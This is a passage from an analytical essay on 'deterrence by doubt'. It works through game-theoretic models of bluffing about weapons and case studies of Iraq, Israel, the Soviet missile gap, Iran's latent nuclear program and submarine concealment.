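In other words, out of 1,000 such states, 45 armed and 570 unarmed ones would make the claim, and 45 is 7.3% of 615. Of the 385 that stay silent, only 5 are armed, or 1.3%. If every state would claim the weapon, the rival's belief stays at 5%. The effect on an attack depends on the deterrence threshold:

| What the rival hears | Its belief that the state is armed | Threshold of 1% | Threshold of 6% |
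|---|---|---|---|
| A claim that every state would make | 5% | Deterred | Not deterred |
| A claim that 90% of armed and 60% of unarmed states would make | 7.3% | Deterred | Deterred |
| Silence, when other states claim at those rates | 1.3% | Deterred | Not deterred |

At the 1% threshold, a 5% doubt is already more than enough to deter an attack, so the claim is unnecessary. At the 6% threshold, which corresponds to a loss about 16 times the gain, the state is protected only if it makes the claim. If the threshold were 10%, the state would be unprotected even with the claim.

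The claim is less useful at the 6% threshold than the table suggests. Since it prevents an attack, more unarmed states will want to make it. Once more than 74% of them do, belief that a claimant is armed drops below 6% and the claim stops working. For the claim to keep working, something other than honesty, such as fear of exposure or sanctions, has to stop enough unarmed states from bluffing.

Claims also hurt the states that don't make them. The rival's belief still averages 5% over all states, so when claims raise its suspicion of the states that make them, its suspicion of silent states falls. If 95% of armed states made the claim instead of 90%, the rival's belief after silence would fall to about 0.7%, which is too low to deter even at the 1% threshold. Unarmed states that were safe when nobody made claims would then have to start bluffing.

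### When a claim of strength brings more attacks

Fearon's argument relies on every B wanting the same response from A. *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt 2019), a RAND working paper prompted by cyber conflict, studies a case in which different defenders want different responses. A defender has either a high or a low ability to retaliate, and can claim either without direct penalty. The attacker hears the claim and decides whether to attack. The defender's warning system may then miss an attack or raise a false alarm, so the defender may fail to retaliate or may retaliate by mistake. A strong defender does more damage by retaliating and, if it was really attacked, also benefits more from doing so.

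Fully honest claims are impossible in this model, because either the strong or the weak defender would gain by misleading the attacker. The model always has an outcome in which the attacker ignores claims, but under some conditions it also has one in which claims are partly informative.

The following illustrative numbers meet those conditions. An attack is worth 1 to the attacker. Retaliation lowers the attacker's payoff by 4 if the defender is strong, by 2 if it is weak, and by 1.5 if the attacker had held back. The warning system detects 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no attack. An attack lowers the defender's payoff by 1, of which a strong defender recovers 0.9 by retaliating and a weak one 0.6. Retaliating by mistake lowers the defender's payoff by 4. The chance that the defender is strong is 5%.

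In the partly informative outcome, strong defenders always claim to be strong, and weak ones do so about 16% of the time. A claim of strength therefore raises the attacker's belief that the defender is strong from 5% to 25%. Yet the attacker attacks 99% of the time after such a claim, and only 43% of the time after an admission of weakness. This happens because a defender that has claimed strength retaliates whatever its warning system reports, so the attacker gains nothing by holding back. A defender that has admitted weakness retaliates only after a warning, and not always then, so an attacker that holds back usually avoids retaliation.

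When claims are informative, the overall chance of attack is 54%. If the attacker ignores claims, three outcomes are possible with the same numbers, with a 43%, 98% or 100% chance of attack. Compared with the 98% outcome, informative claims prevent many attacks and benefit both kinds of defender. Compared with the 43% outcome, they cause more attacks, but strong defenders still gain and weak ones don't lose. Welburn and colleagues call this second effect "anti-deterrence" and question whether deterrence should be the goal in cyber conflict.

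These results depend on a strong defender recovering most of its loss by retaliating, which is plausible when retaliation means shutting down an intrusion. They probably have little relevance to a state suspected of having a few nuclear weapons. Whether or not it has them, such a state wants above all to avoid an attack, so Fearon's argument applies to it more directly.

### Weapons that a demonstration would spoil

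Demonstrating a cyber weapon to convince doubtful rivals can make it useless, because cyber weapons mostly exploit flaws that the target doesn't know about and can repair once it does. Green and Long call capabilities "clandestine" if they may stop working once the enemy understands them. A new tank remains useful after the enemy learns about it, but a method of tracking submarines may not. In the 1960s, the United States was very successful at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, and the United States needed years to recover part of its lost tracking ability.

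Green and Long (2019), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, conclude that a state is more likely to reveal a secret capability if it can be duplicated and the rival may be unable to counter it. Their earlier article gives an example of each choice. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released intercepted Soviet air defense communications to show that Moscow was lying. The ability to intercept them was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defense forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul. The United States never hinted at CANOPY WING, an alleged program to disrupt Soviet command and control, because the Soviets could fairly easily have fixed the weaknesses it exploited. Green and Long partly infer these motives from the outcomes, so the examples illustrate their rule better than they test it. Disclosure may also help a technology spread, a risk that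 Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*.

A strong state may even try to look weak. In the fall of 1950, China wanted to stop American forces from taking over North Korea, but the United States did not believe its warnings. China then secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into Korea. They marched by night and hid by day, and in late November the American command estimated that there were no more than about 70,000. Schelling pointed out that an open deployment might have prevented the American offensive. Slantchev (2009) argues in *Feigning Weakness* that it would also have exposed the troops to air attack and given the Americans time to prepare. China's secrecy made deterrence less likely to succeed but improved its prospects if deterrence failed.

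In Slantchev's model, a state that may be strong or weak demands a share of a prize. Its rival can accept, fight, or prepare and then fight. Suppose that a strong state would win 85% of wars against an unprepared rival and 60% against a prepared one, while a weak state would win 25% and 20%. Each side loses 5% of the prize's value if they fight, the rival loses another 10% if it prepares, and the state is equally likely to be strong or weak. In one equilibrium, a strong state that demands 75% of the prize reveals its strength, and the rival prepares and fights 80% of the time and otherwise accepts. If the strong state demands only 45%, as a weak state would, the rival fights without preparing 40% of the time and otherwise accepts. A strong state gets 59% of the prize on average from either demand, and it demands 45% a third of the time.

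After the state makes a modest demand, its rival still thinks there is a 25% chance that it is strong. Restraint is therefore poor evidence of weakness, which helps explain why doubt about quiet states can last. Slantchev also finds that a strong state pretends to be weak *less* often when being unprepared would hurt the rival more, because the rival then prepares as a precaution.

### Making a claim more credible

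A state can sometimes show what a weapon does without showing how it works. Holmes recommends this approach, and Green and Long think the United States used it with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. The Soviets learned enough to believe in the technology, while an American deception campaign apparently misled them about the details. The CIA had found no Soviet system for countering stealth as of 1988.

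A state can also prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it once, if a bluffer couldn't do the same. In lecture notes titled *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) gives the example of an air force that drops paint on an enemy's dam, which it could do only if it could also have bombed the dam. A single demonstration proves little about quantity, though. A state that tests one bomb might have used up its only one, and the test doesn't show that others would survive a first strike. Holmes adds that a weapon kept so secret that its users never practice with it may perform badly in war, so even its owner may overestimate it.

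Burdensome preparations are another remedy. In Slantchev's notes, a state gets 10 if its opponent backs down and 0 if things stay as they are. Escalating carries a penalty of 5 for a tough state and 11 for a weak one. A weak state would get −1 even from a successful bluff, so only tough states escalate and the opponent can believe them. If the weak state's penalty is 7, it bluffs as often as it would with no penalty, but the opponent resists only 15% of the time instead of half the time, and war is about a third as likely.

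Spending alone may not distinguish armed states from unarmed ones, however, because unarmed states often have more to lose. In the Baliga and Sjöström example, an unarmed small power lost 12 if attacked and an armed one lost only 2, so the unarmed power would spend far more to prevent an attack. Preparations are convincing mainly when an armed state would need them anyway. If missile silos cost 15, a state with missiles may build them because it needs them, but a bluffer wouldn't spend 15 to avoid a loss of 12. Fearon adds that even costly signals don't remove the risk of war and can increase it, since mobilizing troops is often persuasive because it is dangerous.

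A state can also develop a reputation for not bluffing, which Fearon accepts as an exception to his result if similar situations recur often enough. But reputation only discourages bluffing if bluffs are likely enough to be exposed. If a state would gain 10 by bluffing and lose 100 if caught, it has reason to be honest only if the chance of being caught is above 10%. Reputation would be most useful when rivals can't check a capability, but the chance of being caught may then be close to zero, so this is also when reputation is weakest.

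### When the weapon may not be finished

The main objection to deterrence by doubt is that rivals may attack before a weapon is finished. A claim can add to this danger, because whatever makes rivals suspect a finished weapon may also make them suspect an unfinished one. Debs and Monteiro find that peace prevails when military investments are perfectly visible, because a state that started to build a decisive weapon would face attack before finishing it, and so doesn't start. If the state can hide the program, it may be tempted to finish the weapon in secret and reveal it afterward, so its rivals may attack without waiting for proof. A promise not to build the weapon won't reassure them if they can't tell whether the state is keeping it.

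An extension of the threshold formula shows how the two suspicions compete. Let q be the chance that a state is armed now, and m the chance that it will arm soon if it isn't. Its rival loses H if it has to live with an armed state, K if it attacks an unarmed one and L if it attacks an armed one. Suppose L is larger than H, and that attacking an unarmed state ends its program for good. Attacking then costs the rival (1 − q)K + qL on average, while waiting costs it qH + (1 − q)mH. If mH is less than K, waiting is always better. Otherwise, attacking is better if

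q < (mH − K)/(mH − K + L − H).

With K = 10, H = 100 and L = 1,000, the threshold is 1.1% if the state has a 20% chance of arming soon, 4.3% if the chance is 50%, and 8.2% if it is 90%. A 5% suspicion that the state is already armed therefore deters an attack only if the chance of its arming soon is below about 57%.

A claim can change both quantities. Suppose the rival starts with a 5% suspicion that the state is armed and a 50% expectation that, if it isn't, it will arm soon. The rival holds back because its suspicion is above the threshold of 4.3%. The state then claims to have the weapon, which raises the suspicion to 7.3%. But the rival also takes the claim as evidence of a weapons program and raises its expectation to 90%. This raises the threshold to 8.2%, so the rival attacks even though it now thinks the state is more likely to be armed. Premise 1, that doubt about a state's capability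 makes attacking it less attractive, therefore applies only to doubt about a weapon the state may already have.

One reply is that an attacker that can't see a program may also be unable to destroy it. If an attack has only a 50% chance of ending the program, the threshold in the last example falls from 8.2% to 3.7%, so the 7.3% suspicion is again enough to deter. Suspicion that a hidden program has succeeded also grows over time, so the temptation to attack early may not last long.

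Rivals also have choices short of war. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that doesn't know whether a rising one shares its goals. Limited containment gives a hostile rising state less to gain by pretending to be friendly, which makes cooperation better evidence of good intentions. In the model, this evidence is enough to avert preventive war even when power is shifting quickly, unless the rising state's goals are known to be incompatible. Limited containment helps less against a rival that everybody already regards as hostile, and it doesn't reveal whether a weapon exists.

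Deterrence by doubt should therefore outweigh the temptation to attack when a state could plausibly have a usable weapon already and an attacker doesn't know where its facilities are. It should also do so when rivals could tolerate the state being armed, since they would gain little by attacking early. The temptation should be stronger when there is strong evidence of a program but little chance that it has finished, the attacker knows where to strike, and it could not tolerate an armed rival. A state in that position takes a serious risk by claiming to have the weapon, because rivals may believe only that it wants one.

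## Cases: Iraq, Israel, the missile gap and latent nuclear states

Between 1991 and 2003, Iraq was close to the dangerous position just described. Its enemies had strong evidence that it had tried to build a nuclear bomb, and little reason to think it had finished one. But Iraq didn't claim to have a bomb. It said it had no banned weapons, which was true for most of that time, but its enemies didn't believe it.

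### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council banned it from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. The Council made lifting economic sanctions conditional on Iraq's cooperation with inspectors. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study based partly on captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his advisers, describes how he hoped to get through the inspections quickly. Iraq declared only what it thought the inspectors already knew. It secretly destroyed most of the rest, along with records that could have confirmed the destruction, so it later had no convincing proof that the weapons were gone.

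In August 1995, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had overseen the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. He told inspectors about biological warheads for missiles and a crash program to build a nuclear bomb before the Gulf War. Iraq responded by leaving boxes of documents in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm and hinting that inspectors should look there. In 2004 the CIA concluded that this had been a genuine attempt to disclose the programs while saving face, and that major concealment had ended in 1995. At the time, Western analysts took the new information as proof that Iraq was a skilled deceiver that confessed only when caught, and Iraq's rivals grew more suspicious even though it was hiding less.

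When the 2003 invasion turned up no such weapons, a popular explanation was that Saddam had deliberately left others unsure whether he had them. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (Fuhrmann 2024) traces the phrase "deterrence by doubt" to a 2006 book by the journalist Michael Gordon and the retired general Bernard Trainor. Some evidence supports this explanation. In June 2004, Saddam told an FBI agent that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about American punishment for keeping inspectors out. American investigators also reported that some of his generals believed Iraq had hidden weapons until he told them otherwise in December 2002. If his generals believed it, Iraqis who might have rebelled probably did too.

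*Sanctions with Inspectors*, however, reports no new evidence that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran, Israel or an uprising at home. In the recorded meetings, he and his advisers worried mainly about the United States and the Security Council. They feared that each new admission would anger their enemies and make it harder for France and Russia to argue for lifting the sanctions. Saddam eventually decided that the sanctions would stay whatever he did, and that his only choice was whether to have inspectors as well. In 1998, shortly before the inspectors left, he assured his colleagues that Iraq was hiding nothing, "not even one screw".

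The recordings are probably the better evidence about the 1990s. Saddam was talking privately about decisions he still had to make, whereas in 2004 he was a prisoner with a reason to make a disastrous policy look prudent. But he may also have been happy for Iran to doubt that he had disarmed, even though he wanted the United States to believe it. Since both countries heard the same declarations and saw the same inspections, he couldn't easily give them different impressions.

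It is also unclear whether the doubt deterred Iran from anything. No known Iranian record describes Iran dropping a plan to invade Iraq for fear of hidden weapons. Iran fired missiles at the camps of an Iranian opposition group inside Iraq in 1994 and 2001, so any deterrent effect didn't extend to limited attacks.

The doubt did not deter the United States. It had also failed to do so in 1991. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the American-led coalition, feared that Iraq might have a nuclear device, but the coalition launched its ground attack that February anyway. According to Fuhrmann, Iraq hoped to have its first weapon by April of that year.

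In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons but no nuclear weapon. They thought it could make one within a year if it obtained fissile material from abroad. On that estimate, the United States had more reason to attack early than to hold back, and chemical weapons alone were evidently not enough to deter it.

By then, full disclosure might not have saved Iraq either. In April 2002, President George W. Bush said in an interview that he had made up his mind that Saddam needed to go. Iraq readmitted inspectors that November, and the chief inspector, Hans Blix, recalled Iraq's "almost frantic" search for evidence to give them. Bush later wondered why Saddam, if he had no weapons, would subject himself to a war he would almost certainly lose. Yet in March 2003 Bush privately held that American forces would go in even if Saddam left the country.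 In Baliga and Sjöström's terms, he was behaving like a hawk, whom neither doubt nor proof about Iraq's weapons would restrain. But his government also needed support at home and abroad, and its main public argument for the war was the suspicion that Iraq had hidden weapons, so on balance the doubt probably made the invasion more likely.

### Israel's undeclared arsenal

Since the 1960s, Israel has neither confirmed nor denied the existence of its nuclear weapons, a policy known as *opacity*. Baliga and Sjöström offered Israel as an example of a state that benefits from doubt, but Fuhrmann excludes it from his cases of deterrence by doubt. Virtually everyone has believed for decades that Israel is nuclear-armed, and other countries treat it accordingly. They don't know how many weapons it has or when it would use them.

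The best-documented benefit of Israel's nuclear opacity concerns its main ally, the United States. In September 1969, Prime Minister Golda Meir and President Richard Nixon reached an unwritten understanding, which the historian Avner Cohen later reconstructed. Israel would not test a nuclear weapon or announce that it had one, and the United States would stop pressing it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American visits to Israel's reactor at Dimona also ended. An open declaration would have forced the United States to choose between punishing an ally and abandoning its non-proliferation policy.

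Opacity may also have made it easier for Arab governments not to build their own weapons. In 1961, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, vowed to do whatever it took to obtain nuclear weapons if Israel built them. Egypt never built any, and it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981. But it had other reasons for restraint, including the expense and its peace treaty with Israel, so it is hard to say how much opacity contributed.

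Israel's nuclear capability was in real doubt before it assembled its first bombs, around the time of the June 1967 war. That May, Egyptian aircraft flew over Dimona and Israeli leaders feared that Egypt would bomb the reactor, so the unfinished program was at least as much a source of worry for Israel as a protection.

Israel's enemies have attacked it several times since then. Egypt and Syria started a war in 1973, and Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israeli cities in 1991. Iran launched more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel in April 2024 and about 180 ballistic missiles that October (Brewer 2026, *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*). None of these attackers needed to doubt that Israel had nuclear weapons, because they could expect that it wouldn't use them unless its survival was in danger.

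Some writers argue that Israel's nuclear arsenal still limited what Egypt and Syria tried to do in 1973, since they fought for land that Israel had taken in 1967 and didn't try to destroy the country. The argument is plausible but hard to confirm. Egypt's antiaircraft missiles could not protect its army much farther east than the Suez Canal, so it might have planned to stop near the canal even if Israel had had no nuclear weapons.

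### The missile gap

Unlike Israel, the Soviet Union boasted about weapons it didn't have. In August 1957 it announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch proved that the missile existed, but not how many the Soviet Union had. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged high guesses by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. In November 1959 he said that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year.

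Khrushchev's son Sergei, a missile engineer, later recalled objecting that the country had only two or three missiles. He said his father replied that what mattered was for the Americans to believe in Soviet strength, because this would prevent an attack. A son's memory from decades later is weak evidence of a motive, but it fits the small number of missiles the Soviet Union had deployed.

In 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The expected Soviet lead became known as the "missile gap". There is little sign that this expected lead deterred the United States from anything, because President Dwight Eisenhower wasn't looking for an opportunity to attack. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, hoped to use his apparent strength to push the Western powers out of West Berlin, but they stayed.

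The claims did increase American spending on missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and in early 1961 he sped up production of the submarine-launched Polaris and the land-based Minuteman. The United States eventually deployed 656 Polaris missiles and 1,000 Minutemen. Eisenhower had started both programs, and part of this build-up would have happened without Khrushchev's boasts. But Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, said in 1967 that the United States wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

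Surveillance ended the bluff. American U-2 spy planes had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding a large missile force, but they had covered too little of the country to rule one out. In August 1960, the United States recovered the first film from a Corona spy satellite, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961, the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The next month, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric announced that even after a Soviet first strike, the United States could hit back at least as hard as it had been hit.

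The American build-up continued after the gap had disappeared, because the factories, submarines and budgets were already in place. The Soviet Union, now visibly behind, sent missiles to Cuba in 1962. Fuhrmann notes that one aim was to deter an American invasion of the island; another was probably to make up for the shortage of missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet soil. Khrushchev's bluff lasted about four years and left his country facing a stronger rival than it might otherwise have had.

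The outcome might have been different if the United States had been unable to build so many missiles so quickly. A false claim of strength is especially likely to backfire against a richer rival, which can respond by arming instead of backing down. Exaggerating the size of a force is also riskier than hinting at a single hidden bomb, because hundreds of missiles need launch sites and railways that would show up in photographs.

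### Deterrence without a finished weapon

Some states try to protect themselves with a *latent capability*, meaning that they have not produced a weapon but could produce one soon. In March 1977, for example, the Yugoslav general Ivan Kukoč warned that his country would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. He added that the decision depended "least of all on Yugoslavia".

Fuhrmann distinguishes three ways such a capability might deter. They differ in what the target threatens to do and in how *restraint* affects them. Restraint means credible signs that the target won't build a bomb unless it is attacked.

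| Mechanism | What the attacker fears | Effect of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by proliferation | The target will respond by building nuclear weapons | Essential, since an attacker that expects the target to arm anyway has no reason to hold back |
| Deterrence by delayed attack | The target will build a bomb during the conflict and use it | Helpful, since it reduces the temptation to strike early |
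| Deterrence by doubt | The target may already have a bomb and use it at once | Mixed, since it reduces the temptation to strike early but also makes a hidden bomb less likely |

The first two have a weakness that deterrence by doubt avoids if the doubt is strong enough. Retaliation takes time, so an attacker may hope to win, or to destroy the target's nuclear facilities, before a bomb is ready. Its leaders may also not think that far ahead, or may care less about a danger that would come after they leave office.

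In Fuhrmann's theory, each mechanism works only if the stakes are high enough to make a state's threat believable and rivals know that the state can make the material for a bomb, either by enriching uranium or by extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. Countries have needed about ten years on average to produce significant quantities of this material, and only 7 of the 18 that tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges succeeded. A state that already has plants for making it can therefore arm much sooner than one that doesn't. It is also likely to have more sites, some perhaps secret, which makes a disarming strike harder.

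Rivals also have to be thinking about the possibility that a state might build a bomb. In the early 1980s, Belgium could probably have built one about as quickly as Argentina, but only Argentina had an active program to produce bomb material, and Fuhrmann finds that only Argentina worried other governments.

Fuhrmann expects deterrence by doubt to be unlikely for restrained states, because rivals believe them when they say they have no bomb. It becomes possible for states that are racing to build one, but those states give their rivals the strongest reason to attack. He calls such programs "high-risk, high-reward". A state therefore can't simply add doubt to the other two mechanisms, because the behavior that creates doubt undermines deterrence by proliferation.

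Fuhrmann tested the theory with 20 case studies and a database of nuclear facilities, which NSI's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), a summary of his talk, describes as covering 1939 to 2012. His statistical chapter, *Reaping Rewards* (2024), examines what happens to fatal military disputes, international crises, other countries' foreign policy preferences and American troop deployments when a country first acquires a latent capability. It is designed to make comparisons that resemble an experiment, instead of relying on a simple correlation between latency and peace.

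The results are mixed. According to NSI, states with a latent capability and a restrained program tend to get more favorable policies from their adversaries, while states that pursue weapons often face entrenched opposition and sometimes preventive strikes. The publisher's description of Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* likewise says that latency enhances deterrence but also triggers conflict and arms races. Fuhrmann predicted that the benefits might be small and inconsistent. The outcomes he studied don't separate the three mechanisms, so a fall in disputes wouldn't show that doubt about a hidden bomb caused it.

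Earlier statistical studies reached different conclusions. Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach found in 2015 that latent states were less likely to become targets in disputes. Two years later, Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark used a different design and found no significant effect. Jones, Mattiacci and Nordstrom, in *How leader's type shapes the effect of nuclear latency on dispute involvement*, argue that latency changes how different types of leaders behave. If so, an average over all leaders could hide large effects.

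Other skeptics reject the idea on theoretical grounds. Kenneth Waltz, who thought that finished nuclear weapons kept the peace, called arsenals that states could quickly assemble "at best a shaky deterrent" and expected states to race to finish their weapons in a crisis. Tristan Volpe, who studies how states bargain with their nuclear programs, pointed out that a state far from a bomb can't easily make its threat to build one believable, while a state very close can't easily convince others that it will stop there.

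### Iran before and after the strikes of June 2025

Iran had the second problem. Brewer writes that by October 2023 it could make enough uranium for its first bomb within weeks. But it had stopped an organized weapons program in 2003, and until mid-2024 American intelligence agencies judged that it wasn't doing the key work needed to produce a testable device. Its rivals therefore had little reason to fear that it already had a bomb. Iran relied on deterrence by proliferation, so its experience offers much less evidence about deterrence by doubt.

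For a few months this seemed to work. In November 2023 and March 2024, the United States chose not to seek a formal censure of Iran at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear facilities. Western diplomats said Washington feared Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear program. This is unusually direct evidence of deterrence, because it comes from people who knew why the United States held back. But American officials also doubted that a censure would accomplish much. In January 2024, the head of Iran's nuclear organization said his country had already achieved deterrence without breaking any rules.

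The threats became explicit that April. After Israel bombed an Iranian consulate in Syria and Iran fired missiles and drones in return, the officer in charge of protecting Iran's nuclear sites warned that Iran would reconsider its policy on nuclear weapons if Israel attacked those sites. Israel then struck air-defense equipment that guarded a nuclear site, but not the site itself. Iranian leaders may have concluded that the threat had worked. But Israel had shown that it could reach the site's defenses, and it may have been holding back only temporarily.

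Iran's other means of deterrence soon weakened. In September 2024, Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group allied with Iran, and destroyed about two-thirds of the group's rockets and missiles. Iran toned down its nuclear threats and quietly did more of the work needed for a weapon. Brewer thinks Iran's leaders had come to see the program as a deterrent that itself needed protection.

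Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025. Nine days later, as the researcher Ramez Salah recounts, American aircraft bombed the nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Brewer concludes that Iran's program provoked an attack instead of deterring one. Another explanation, compatible with Brewer's, is that the decline of Hezbollah and of Iran's air defenses made it much less dangerous for Israel to act on the motive the program gave it.

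Whether this counts against Fuhrmann's theory depends on how one defines restraint. Brewer thinks Iran arguably met all the conditions for success, describing the third as a program "not unambiguously intended to produce nuclear weapons". Iran fits that description, since it hadn't decided to build a bomb. But Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, says a country must be able to reassure others that it isn't bent on arming. By that standard Iran failed, because Israel wasn't reassured. This version is harder to test, since an attack may be the clearest sign that reassurance has failed. Fuhrmann names Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as the countries best placed to benefit. All three are American allies, so it would be hard to tell whether their latent capability or the alliance was deterring anyone.

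The strikes also greatly increased doubt about Iran's uranium stockpile. The IAEA had estimated that, as of the day Israel attacked, Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. By the agency's yardstick, that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency could not establish the stockpile's size, composition or location.

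This new doubt didn't protect Iran from another war, which the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026, with an operation that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei (NUS Middle East Institute, *The Fallout from the Failure of Israeli and Iranian Deterrence*). Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that nuclear facilities were attacked again. Missing uranium suggests a future weapon more than a finished one, so it may strengthen the case for attacking early.

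In June 2026, the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to resume (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026), but Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*). On November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Inspectors still had no access to the sites bombed in June 2025 (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). In the previous quarter, they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026). Iran cited security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information.

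A refusal like this is hard to interpret because Iran may be hiding work on a bomb, protecting what is left from another attack, or withholding access so it can trade it in negotiations. INSS (2026), an Israeli research institute, reports that Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Khamenei and former defense minister, said on television in October 2025 that he would support building a bomb if he could return to the 1990s. His remark suggests that the failure of latent deterrence may make finished weapons more attractive, though it doesn't establish what Iran is doing now.

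### What cases can't settle

Successful deterrence is hard to document because leaders seldom write down that they wanted to attack but were too afraid, and those who didn't attack may never have planned to. Researchers can instead study attacks that governments considered. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a state seriously considered a preventive strike on an enemy's nuclear plants. Such cases can show what changed a government's mind, but they don't include attacks that seemed too dangerous even to discuss.

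Another difficulty is that states don't acquire doubtful or latent capabilities at random. Suppose that 30 countries out of 100 have a dangerous enemy. Each of these 30 has a 20% chance of being attacked in a given decade, or 10% if it has a latent capability. The other 70 have a 2% chance either way. If only the 30 endangered countries acquire the capability, about 3 of them will be attacked, along with 1 or 2 of the others. Latent states will then face five times the risk of the rest, even though the capability has cut their risk in half.

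The bias can also run the other way, because rich countries with powerful allies can afford advanced nuclear industries and might be safe even without those industries. Studying what changes when a country first acquires the capability, as Fuhrmann does, helps account for differences between countries that stay the same over time. It helps less if the country started enriching uranium because it saw a new threat coming.

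The available records are also a biased sample. Historians can study Saddam's private meetings because American forces overthrew him and captured the recordings. A government that has protected itself by keeping others in doubt about its weapons has good reason to keep its files closed, as Israel still does with most of its nuclear records.

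## Whether surveillance beats concealment

Everyone knows Russia and China have nuclear weapons, whereas Iraq's rivals didn't know whether it had banned weapons at all. An attacker hesitates to strike Russian or Chinese nuclear forces because it can't tell where every weapon is at the moment of the attack. How long that hesitation lasts depends on whether the two states can keep hiding their weapons as sensors and software improve.

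### What rivals may safely see

A state loses little if rivals know that it has a second-strike force and roughly how large the force is. In *Statement for the Record*, written for a US congressional commission on China, Erickson (2026) puts the Chinese arsenal at more than 600 operational warheads and cites a Pentagon estimate that China's newest submarine-launched missile, the JL-3, can fly about 10,000 kilometers. Neither figure would help an attacker find a submarine. Publicity may even help the owner. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, a technical assessment of Chinese, Russian and American missile submarines, Stefanick (2025) says that a state relying on such submarines has to convince its adversary that they would survive.

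A weapon's current location must stay hidden if the weapon couldn't withstand a nearby explosion. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles are easy to destroy once an attacker has found them, so they depend on moving and hiding. Missile silos rely instead on reinforced walls for protection. *Is the Hunt Back On*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that private researchers found China's new silo fields in commercial satellite images.

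Even a harmless-looking count of targets helps a searcher know when the search is complete. Stefanick lists reliable information about the number of targets among the things that make tracking easier. An attacker that has located ten submarines can stop looking if it knows there are only ten, but otherwise it can't rule out an eleventh. Its doubt is then about whether a weapon exists, even though everybody knows about the rest of the force.

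A weapon hidden from one sensor may also be visible to another. North Korea hid an experimental missile submarine from ordinary satellite cameras by keeping it under a dockside awning. 38 North's *SAR Imagery Reveals the Presence of Concealed Submarine* (2020) showed the vessel in commercial images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture from reflected radio waves and works at night and through cloud. Stefanick assumes that satellites can detect any submarine in port or on the surface, so that concealment begins only when it dives.

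### Finding submarines at sea

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, but sound travels a long way in it. According to CSBA's *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End*, the US Navy discovered during early exercises that its nuclear submarines gave off continuous machinery noise. It began to quiet its boats and placed a network of listening devices off the American coast and at the narrow passages Soviet submarines had to use. The Soviets were slower to respond. Stefanick quotes David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, as saying of the navy's tracking of Soviet missile submarines that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

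That advantage has shrunk as submarines have become quieter. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. A submarine that only listens doesn't reveal itself, but it learns a sound's direction and little about its distance. It has to maneuver to work out the distance, and to keep doing this for weeks it must be faster than its target and just as quiet. It can instead send out pulses of sound and listen for echoes, but the target can usually hear the pulses from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echoes, so the target has time to leave.

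False alarms are a further difficulty. Suppose a system divides 3 million square kilometers of ocean into 30,000 patches, five of which contain submarines. If it wrongly reports a submarine in 1% of the empty patches, each full scan produces about 300 false reports and at most five true ones. A less sensitive system would produce fewer false reports but miss more submarines. Stefanick adds that tracking software joins separate reports into a path, and that a path made of false reports can look exactly like a real one. Above a certain density of false alarms, tracking can break down however much computing power is available.

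He also works out how long a search would take in waters the size of those where Russia or China keeps its missile submarines. Five submarines patrol 3 million square kilometers, each in its own known sector. Ten American attack submarines move at 10 kilometers an hour, and each detects everything within 10 kilometers on either side. Together they sweep 2,000 square kilometers an hour and cover the area in about 63 days. If the targets stood still, the search would then be over. But a moving submarine may enter water that the searchers have already covered, so the chance of finding it within t days is about

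1 − e^(−t/63).

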